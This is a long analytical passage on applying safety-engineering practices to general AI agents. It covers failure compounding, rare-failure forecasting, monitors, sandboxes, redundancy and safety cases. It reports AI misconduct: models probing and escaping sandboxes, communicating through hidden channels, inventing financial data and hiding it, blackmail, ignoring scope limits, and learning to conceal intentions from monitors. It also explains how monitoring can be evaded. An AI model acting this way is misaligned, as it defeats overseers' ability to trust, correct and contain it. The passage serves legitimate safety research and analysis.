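Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar model fits data from METR, which times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI model of early 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks (METR estimated 15 minutes)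 and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 50 seconds.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours, where a constant risk of failure would give about 6%.

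The constant failure rate now looks doubtful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time is a quarter to a sixth of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, while a constant rate implies about a third. In 2026 Ord himself concluded that the risk of failure per minute probably declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that decline.

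When tasks vary in difficulty, an agent's risk of failure can appear to fall over time even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, it would complete only 25% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks safer than the first because most runs that reach it are runs of easy tasks.

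Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of the same one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is 41% of the time in this example. A higher rate suggests that the risk rises during a task, and a lower rate suggests that it falls. In one release of METR's data, Zhao found signs of a rising risk for all five frontier models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that runs of a task are independent and that longer tasks are not inherently harder per minute. Even the clearer result, from the earlier release, could arise because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

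The steps in a run are not independent either. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models that answer without first writing out their reasoning are influenced by their own earlier answers, so one mistake makes others more likely. Removing the earlier answers from the model's input reduced the effect. If 99.9% is the average over all runs, then 37% is too low, because the mistakes cluster in fewer runs and more runs have none.

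Recovering from mistakes matters even more. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.01% of steps cause lasting damage, and the success rate over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR found in 2025 that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4 had, although agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. *LEAD* (2026) cites evidence that larger models make fewer mistakes per step but that their mistakes still compound, and it recommends dividing long tasks into parts. But an agent can't undo a step like publishing a malicious package, so the calculation without recovery remains a fair guide for irreversible actions.

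### Rare failures among many requests

A general system also receives many requests. If one request in a million leads to a failure, a billion requests produce about 1,000 failures. A test with 1,000 requests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about three million clean results to rule out a failure rate that high.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from small tests. If a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests, a simple count treats all 1,000 alike, although some may have come much closer to succeeding. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability p that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour. They can often calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer, without waiting for that answer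 to appear. They convert p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ falls in roughly a straight line once ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests typically has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The straight line implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast p for the worst request is about 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000.

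They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

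In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

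The overall risk can be high even if every request is nearly harmless. The probability of at least one failure in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

A million requests with a p of one in a million each give 63%.

This work is useful for the problem of scale, and an error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the alternative is no estimate. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and always to more requests of the same kinds. A wider task also brings new kinds of request, which they did not study.

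### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, proved a limit on control that people sometimes cite against general AI systems. He pictured control as a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. When a disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and chooses a response, and the cell where that row and column meet gives the outcome.

The law applies when no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that if the controller always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With c columns, each outcome then appears at most c times in the table, so the controller can bring about any one outcome for at most c disturbances. If there are r disturbances, it must leave at least r/c different outcomes.

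With 4,096 disturbances and 64 responses, a controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 64. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller fails for at least 4,032 of the disturbances, no matter how well it chooses its responses.

The limit can disappear if an outcome may repeat within a column. If it may appear up to k times, the minimum is r/(kc). When each response can deal with 64 disturbances in the same way, the minimum falls to 4,096/(64 × 64) = 1, and the law no longer rules out perfect control. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and escapes poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Each action suits many situations, so the bacterium contradicts the popular version of the law, that only variety can destroy variety, without contradicting the theorem.

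Ashby's law also describes the failures of learned systems poorly. It assumes that the controller knows which disturbance has occurred and what each response will do. A language model can write almost any text, so it rarely lacks a suitable response. Uber's test car could brake, but its software failed to recognise in time that it should.

### One rule for many situations

The best reply to the counting argument is that a good rule covers many scenes at once. Suppose a car must stop if any of three of the twelve conditions holds, and the other nine are irrelevant. The 4,096 scenes then fall into eight groups, and eight tests are enough to check the rule, provided that the car ignores the other nine conditions. Machine learning works for the same reason. The CoinRun agent could jump its way through levels it had never seen, and Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities with very different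 streets.

But a tester can't assume that the car ignores the other nine. Maier and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and so failed on insects against other backgrounds. A developer who thought the background was irrelevant would put every insect photograph in one group and test a few of them, but the learned rule divides the photographs by background. The number of tests needed therefore depends on the learned rule, and nobody knows how to read that rule off a large network's parameters.

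Software engineers have a compromise between testing a few groups and testing everything. A bug usually appears only under certain conditions, and often only one or two of them matter. Combinatorial testing exploits this by choosing tests that include every combination of a small number of conditions. These four tests cover every pair of values for three conditions:

| Test | Rain | Dark | School bus |
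|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns together contain all four combinations of yes and no. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. For twelve conditions, seven tests can cover every pair, while exhaustive testing takes 4,096. However, the four tests would miss a fault that requires rain, darkness and a school bus together.

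How well this works depends on how many conditions a typical fault involves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this from 1999 to 2004, and its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions caused most failures and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) summarises evidence from real software that tests of all pairs found about 70% of faults, tests of all triples found 90%, and tests of all sets of six found 100% in the systems examined. Kuhn, who worked on the NIST research, called the data from six such studies "certainly not conclusive".

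Other results are less favourable. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) cite a study of planning software for spacecraft in which tests of all pairs found more than 80% of some types of bug but only about half of others. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020), tests of all pairs found 52% of the faults that the researchers had inserted into train-control software, and tests of all sets of four found only 60%. Inserted faults may differ from natural ones, but the researchers also suggest that tests should account for timing and the system's state. Timing and state matter even more for an agent, because its situation depends on everything it has done so far.

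*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the idea to learned systems. Developers first have to name the conditions to test and divide continuous quantities, such as brightness, into a finite set of values. In hindsight, the San Francisco crash involved only three conditions: another car had struck a pedestrian, the robotaxi's body hid her from its sensors, and the map mislabelled the edge of the lane. Testing every set of three conditions would have covered this combination if all three had been on the list. Combinatorial testing makes a long list manageable, but it doesn't identify conditions that developers left out. An agent may also act differently each time, so each test has to be run many times.

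### Does broad training make systems more robust?

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and the classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. The best models on the old set were generally also the best on the new one, so the progress on the benchmark had been real. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later argued that a subtle bias in the choice of the new photographs explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

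Training on more varied data made a larger difference. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. It matched a standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's own examples. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard classifier 25.2%. Tuning CLIP to ImageNet, a narrower dataset, raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted test sets.

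However, some inputs were still unfamiliar to CLIP. It read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels, because its training data contained hardly any similar images. Its developers acknowledged that CLIP did little to solve the underlying problem of generalisation and mostly relied on varied data to make new inputs familiar. Varied data still helps with the kinds of input it covers, but an average over many test sets can hide a failure on one of them.

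Safe conduct depends on what a system does with its judgements as well as on how accurate they are. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that the internet was real, the model recognised far more often that it might be real but went ahead just as often.

Training that targets conduct directly provides more encouraging evidence. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on health conversations, and its conduct improved on other subjects too. But harmful conduct can spread in the same way, as it did after Betley and colleagues' training on insecure code, so whether the spread helps depends on what the training taught. Neither result shows that a model that becomes more accurate in unfamiliar settings also becomes safer there.

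### Intelligence as well as scope

Some people argue that control becomes harder as systems become more intelligent, even if their tasks stay the same. In one version of this argument, a more intelligent agent has a better model of the world, and anyone predicting its actions needs a model at least as good, which a less intelligent observer lacks.

This argument rules out one method of control, which is to work out each action in advance and check it. But it proves too little, because an observer rarely needs to predict every action, as Deep Blue shows. Greater ability can even make a system easier to predict. For example, a perfect tomato sorter always gives the correct answer.

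Maier and colleagues start from the gap between a trained model and the best possible one. They divide it into three parts:

gap = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops short of the best fit to its data, estimation error because the data is finite, and approximation error because the network cannot represent every rule. Optimisation error can be negative, since stopping early can improve a model's performance on new data, but the total of the three cannot be negative and in practice is never zero. Developers also cannot write down exactly what they want. The aim a model ends up with therefore always differs somewhat from the intended one.

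A small difference between what a system maximises and what people value can become important under strong optimisation, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a system maximises a measure x, while the value to people is x − x²/10. Raising x helps people until x = 5, but the value falls to zero at x = 10 and to −20 at x = 20. A developer who had tested only up to x = 3 would have seen only improvement. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point beforehand, that severe failure is plausibly the default, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

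The example shows that such a turning point is possible, and not knowing where it lies is a good reason for caution. But the example isn't evidence that the turning point is near, or that every measure has one. An error that is never exactly zero may still be too small to matter, and more data can shrink it. A newer model isn't necessarily worse either, as Mythos 5.1's better record in simulated jobs shows. Anthropic changes several things between models, though, so this record isn't evidence that capability helps.

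The more modest claim that capability widens the task in practice has better support. OpenAI's long-running model had the same task and tools as the earlier models that gave up on the GitHub submission, but it could use more of the available choices over more steps, so both b and T were larger.

### Less evidence or worse behaviour

A wider task always leaves testers with less direct evidence about each situation, because there are more situations to cover and rare failures take many trials to detect. Whether the system also behaves worse depends on how it generalises. It may handle thousands of untested scenes safely if its rule is right across whole regions of the task, but if the rule relies on foliage, or on the coin always being at the end of the level, one new condition can cause failures in thousands of scenes.

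The two questions have different answers for Waymo. Its cars face far more situations than ACAS Xu does, and nobody can prove much about how they will behave, yet they have very few serious crashes. Confidence in the cars comes from 271 million miles on ordinary streets, and it did not extend to closed freeway lanes. Nobody has a comparable record for agents that work unsupervised for days, and those agents' own choices help determine which situations they meet.

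## Which engineering practices carry over to general systems

Aircraft and nuclear reactors also meet situations that nobody has tested, and most stay safe because engineers don't rely on testing alone. Their other practices each depend on an assumption about the system. For a general AI system, several of these assumptions fail inside the model, but some still hold for the permissions, networks and people around it.

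### Stated operating limits

Limiting where a robotaxi drives works because the company can define the limits beforehand and can usually tell when the car is about to leave them. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending such limits, known as operational design domains, to general models. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She argues that an assessor should likewise evaluate a general model for one intended use, not for every conceivable task. The assessor would work through a checklist covering the application, the people involved and their roles, the ways harm could arise, the protected groups it could affect, and the assets at risk, and then rate each hazard for severity and likelihood.

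Suppose a bank uses a general model to answer customers, and forbids it to transfer more than £100 or to give investment advice. Ordinary software can enforce the transfer limit by rejecting larger sums, however the customer phrases the request. Deciding whether a sentence counts as investment advice takes judgement, so the bank needs people or another model to do it, and they will sometimes be wrong. Operating limits therefore carry over well when they restrict what an agent can access or spend, and less well when they restrict the subjects it discusses or the purposes it is used for. A written instruction is weaker than a software-enforced permission because a model may stop following it. Mythos 5, for example, often stopped following Anthropic's reminder about scope within a few turns.

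Under Khlaaf's approach, a company with 200 uses for one model needs 200 assessments, which removes much of the saving that made a general model attractive.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers often look for hazards using failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list a system's parts, the ways each part can fail, how often each failure occurs and its effects. This suits valves and relays, which wear out at measurable rates. Khlaaf argues that it doesn't suit software, whose failures come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do, as on Ariane 5. The method is even harder to apply to a learned model, because the model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

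Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of this, such as an inaccurate model of the process it controls.

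For Anthropic's security exercises, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, these questions might produce the following list:

| Way a command can be unsafe | In the exercises |
|---|---|
| Omitted | Nobody ends the run when the target shuts down |
| Given | The agent attacks a machine outside the exercise |
| Given at the wrong time | Staff check the network connections after the tests have begun |
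| Continued too long | The agent keeps looking for the flag when the exercise has become impossible |

The main problem was that Anthropic and its contractor had different beliefs about the internet connection. A list of component failures would have missed this because the connection itself worked, but STPA analysts look for such differences. This example was analyzed in hindsight, so it doesn't prove that an analyst would have found the problem beforehand.

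An agent that can write any command has too many possible commands to list, so analysts have to group them by effect, such as sending data out, deleting it, spending money or publishing something. The number of groups grows far more slowly than the number of possible action sequences, so System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits open-ended tasks better than an analysis based on a list of parts. Analysts still have to identify the losses they want to prevent, and a new use of the agent can introduce new losses.

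Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses Leveson's work to distinguish safety from reliability. A model's error rate is not enough to show whether the system around it is safe. A very accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if people use it to single out a group for mistreatment. Aviation stays safe with imperfect weather forecasts because crews receive current measurements and train for sudden changes.

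### Redundancy

If each of three computers gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, and the errors are independent, a majority vote fails only about three times in a million. If the errors share a cause, the vote may be no better than a single computer. The identical guidance units on Ariane 5 had this weakness.

Engineers hoped to avoid such common-mode failures by having separate teams write different programs for the same job. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran every version on a million generated inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the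 failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Many of the students had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

Language models share much more than a specification, since they learn from overlapping text by similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement would occur even between models with nothing in common, because some wrong options are tempting, and mistakes in the answer key might explain a little more. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported that models acting as judges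 favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

Whether two models' errors are independent matters if a developer wants one model to catch what the other misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of an agent's harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many.

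Backups that work on different principles are more promising. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm or alert staff. For example, a blocked network connection still works if a model that reads transcripts misjudges them. However, a capable agent can search for ways around safeguards, which a worn-out valve can't do, so a single agent can be the common cause that defeats several layers. OpenAI's long-running model searched for a way out of its sandbox. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the attacking and defending models are closely related, they may have the same blind spots.

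### Modularity

Modular design lets engineers check each part separately, as long as the parts affect one another only through known connections. A large neural network has no such parts. The same weights contribute to many tasks, which is probably why training GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed its answers to unrelated questions.

The software around a model can be modular. During training, OpenAI now runs its models in sandboxes with restricted privileges, puts virtual machines between them and the underlying computers, and cuts the cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

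Such boundaries fail when two parts share something that nobody counted as a connection. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's models used software repositories or websites to communicate and share information. Isolation also makes a system less useful, because tasks such as booking flights require internet access. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on sandboxes during training, when a model can manage without the internet, and more on alignment as the model gains access to the outside world.

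### Certification testing

Standards for safety-critical equipment set a target for the probability that a safety function fails when needed. For rarely used functions, the strictest level in the standard IEC 61508 allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, about 30,000 tests without a failure would establish this with 95% confidence, provided that the tests resemble real demands. Engineers can design such tests for a reactor's shutdown system because they can describe what will trigger it. This is harder for a general model because its demands depend on its users, and good results on legal questions prove little about medical ones.

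A test also needs a clear way to tell success from failure. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that tests of general models often lack one. A summary of a police file can contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving something out. Automated tests should make code easier to check, but Relins and Birks cite evidence that code that passed its tests was frequently still unfit for use.

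Certifiers of ordinary software require more rigorous design methods for more critical functions, rather than relying on measured failure rates. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods, such as analysing code without running it, don't transfer to learned models, and formal verification still works only for fairly small networks. Certification remains realistic for one use of one version, where people can check the answers. Each update needs a new assessment, or at least a good argument that the old one still applies.

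### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Run-time monitoring is supposed to catch failures that testing missed. This works only if the failures look different from normal operation and someone can intervene before they cause harm.

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input x a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold t:

flag x if s(x) > t

Developers can set the threshold t from familiar data alone, for example so that the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs. They also need examples of unfamiliar inputs to measure how many of them the detector catches.

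A common score uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier produces a number zᵢ for each class i, and a formula converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + ⋯)

The score is 1 minus the highest probability. Suppose the tomato sorter gives an ordinary tomato 2 for "ripe" and 0 for "unripe". The probability of "ripe" is then 0.88 and the score is 0.12. If the sorter gives a very soft, very dark plum 6 and 0, the probability rises to 0.998 and the score falls to 0.002, so the plum looks more familiar than the tomato. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that networks of ReLU units, like those for ACAS Xu, typically become almost certain of their answers as inputs move far from the training data.

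Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. But a network that has learned to sort tomatoes may represent only colour and softness, and a plum can match a ripe tomato on both. In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that both approaches measure something other than whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what separates cats from dogs, so it may be confident about an aeroplane that has one of those features. It may also be unsure about an ordinary dog that looks a bit like a cat. They found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove this mismatch.

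Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. In their setting, a detector learns only from familiar examples. It is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, in unknown proportions, and must classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. The problem counts as learnable if, given enough data, some method comes as close as desired to the best available rule for any mixture.

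One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an unfamiliar variety of tomato looks exactly like a familiar one. The best rule is to accept all fruit with this appearance if 10% of it is unfamiliar, and to flag it all if 90% is. The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector that always accepts such fruit, or always flags it, has an error rate 80 percentage points higher than the best rule in one of the two cases. Training on more examples of familiar fruit doesn't reduce this gap.

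Fang and colleagues proved another impossibility result for cases without overlap, where the range of inputs is unlimited and the family of rules has limited flexibility. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap, and the family of rules is flexible enough. A detector can then flag whatever it hasn't seen before, but to avoid constant false alarms it may need about as many examples as there are possible inputs. Even for small black-and-white images, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs. A detector can still work well in a particular factory, against kinds of fruit its developers have in mind.

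When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the familiar ones, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. It would raise 95 false alarms over 1,900 familiar actions, which is about as many actions as Mythos 5 took in its longest incident. For a general model, novelty is also a poor sign of danger, because almost every long prompt is new in some respect and a harmful run can consist of ordinary commands.

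### Monitoring what an agent does

OpenAI's monitors therefore look for harmful conduct. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical boundary is at stake, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, partly to extend this monitoring.

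An hour is quick for a large organisation, but OpenAI's July model took about that long to find a hole in its sandbox. A monitor on this schedule limits how long misconduct lasts. To prevent an irreversible action, the action has to be held until the review is finished.

Monitoring also requires signs of misconduct to stay visible, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the criteria for the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

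OpenAI wants to base these limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. That is a serious gap for agents, which depend on such reasoning. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Staged release and incident reporting

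A staged release relies on early failures being small, on someone noticing them, and on the lessons applying to the next stage. OpenAI's internal trial of its long-running model met these conditions fairly well. OpenAI now treats research, employee use and outside use as separate stages, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

Waymo expanded city by city, which limited the variety of streets its cars encountered as well as the number of passengers. Releasing a general model to 1% of customers limits how many people a fault can affect, but not the variety of requests, since those customers may ask about law, medicine and software on the first day. Developers would come closer to Waymo's method if they widened permissions in stages, for instance by letting an agent first read files, then propose changes, and later make them.

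On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour and a framework for disclosing more. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Incidents qualify even if they cause no harm. Aviation has likewise long collected reports of near misses, because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

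But OpenAI decides what to report. According to The Standard, it acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. OpenAI also warns that the six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's first search of its own test runs was more informative about frequency, because Anthropic gave both the number of runs searched and the number with break-ins.

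### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For Anthropic's security exercises, one of the smaller claims would have been that the machines had no internet connection. The writer would have had to attach the record of a check, and would have found that there was none.

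Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases, which are arguments for why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Ideally, a safety case would put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The simplest argument is that a model is too weak to do serious damage, but this has become harder to make. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. A safety case for such a model has to rely on how it behaves and on the safeguards around it, and the evidence for these is weaker.

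OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for frontier training on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes with models from the current training run, and store transcripts where no one can alter them. They should also hide a model's reasoning from automated graders, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down.

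According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines would also let the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. It is easier to argue that a system is safe during training than after release, because during training the developer chooses the tasks and can disconnect the machines, while customers choose the tasks after release. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

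The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be far better than current practice, but he doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also distrusts the habit of listing risks. Every safety case has this weakness, but it matters more when the task is open, because the list of risks is longer and keeps changing. He wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. OpenAI's reporting framework already does this in part by including attempts to evade oversight.

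The practices compare as follows:

| Practice | What it assumes | When the task is open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating limits | People can state the limits and notice a breach | Works for permissions, less well for subjects and purposes |
| Component failure lists | Known parts fail at measurable rates | Fails for the model, works for hardware |
| STPA | People can name the losses and the commands that could cause them | Largely works if analysts group commands by effect |
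| Redundancy | Backups fail independently | Weak between similar models, better between different kinds of safeguard |
| Modularity | Parts interact only through known connections | Fails inside the model, works around it if no hidden channel exists |
| Certification testing | Tests resemble use and have clear right answers | Works for one use of one version |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs look different and signal danger | Mostly fails |
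| Monitoring of conduct | Misconduct shows before the harm is done | Useful, but slow for some agents and harder with abler models |
| Staged release and incident reporting | Early failures are small, visible and instructive | Useful if developers widen permissions gradually and report fully |
| Safety cases | People know the context and the main hazards | Most credible for training and other controlled settings |

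### Complexity and feedback

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that reliability, modularity and redundancy are not enough. He regards deep networks as complex adaptive systems, in which many parts interact and adjust to their surroundings. Attempts to control such systems often backfire. For example, a highway built to relieve congestion can attract so many drivers that traffic gets worse. Making each part more reliable doesn't help when failures come from the interactions. Networks also tend to learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse. Steinhardt concedes that artificial neurons are not adaptive agents like drivers, and that resistance to change was not yet common in networks when he wrote.

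He would add other measures, such as training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, keeping a variety of models that can check one another, and not building some systems at all. He also wants strong oversight from the beginning of training, because a model that first learns to fool weak supervisors could keep getting better at deception as the supervisors improve.

One critic finds the argument partly circular, since people call a system complex partly because they can't control it. The critic also objects that most of the examples end after a single attempt. If people keep trying, they learn something from each attempt that they can use in the next. For example, a city whose highway fills up can introduce a toll.

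Some evidence from 2026 supports the critic. Mythos 5 often tried to cross the sandbox boundary in simulated jobs, and its successor never did. But feedback only helps if people notice a failure, survive it and learn the right lesson. Anthropic took months to notice its January incident, and its first remedy for blackmail did little. Steinhardt's case is most convincing where a correction changes the evidence developers rely on. If they penalise a model for admitting bad intentions, it may admit them less often but still have them, and the next round of feedback will then mislead the developers.

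### Keeping tasks narrow

If the practices work best for limited tasks, developers could keep tasks limited. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron in his response to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which he criticises for concentrating on technical safeguards. Software has no physical limits to keep it simple, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. For many safety-critical purposes, Dobbe prefers simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

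His argument supports a weaker claim than his slogan. Any claim of safety needs a context, whether it is about the sepsis model or a chatbot. The argument shows that nobody can declare a general model safe for every use at once, but it doesn't rule out that a particular use, with the right safeguards, is safe.

Relins and Birks, who study policing, also prefer narrow tools where they are available. A tool that estimates the risk of reoffending has a defined output, so researchers can measure its errors, compare them between ethnic groups and apply what they learn to similar tools elsewhere. The officer using it contributes facts the tool lacks. If a general model summarises a 100-page file, the officer can verify the summary only by reading all 100 pages, which uses up the time the model saved. Relins and Birks conclude that general models cannot offer large savings if people review their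 output carefully. This is too pessimistic for tasks where checking is much easier than doing, such as solving an equation, but it seems right for most summaries.

Narrow tools cost more because they need labelled data and specialists, and Relins and Birks accept that often no workable narrow tool will be available. They also recommend that police forces pause operational use of general models until there is evidence for each kind of task, so the public would lose whatever benefits those models offer in the meantime. A narrow tool can still fail badly, as the sepsis model did. Narrow training can even make a system more brittle, as it did with the standard ImageNet classifier, which performed poorly on sketches.

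A developer can avoid this last drawback by giving a broadly trained model a narrow task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes providing general ability through many bounded services, including services that develop new services. One of his examples is a translation service, which benefits from wide knowledge of the world but has only the task of translating.

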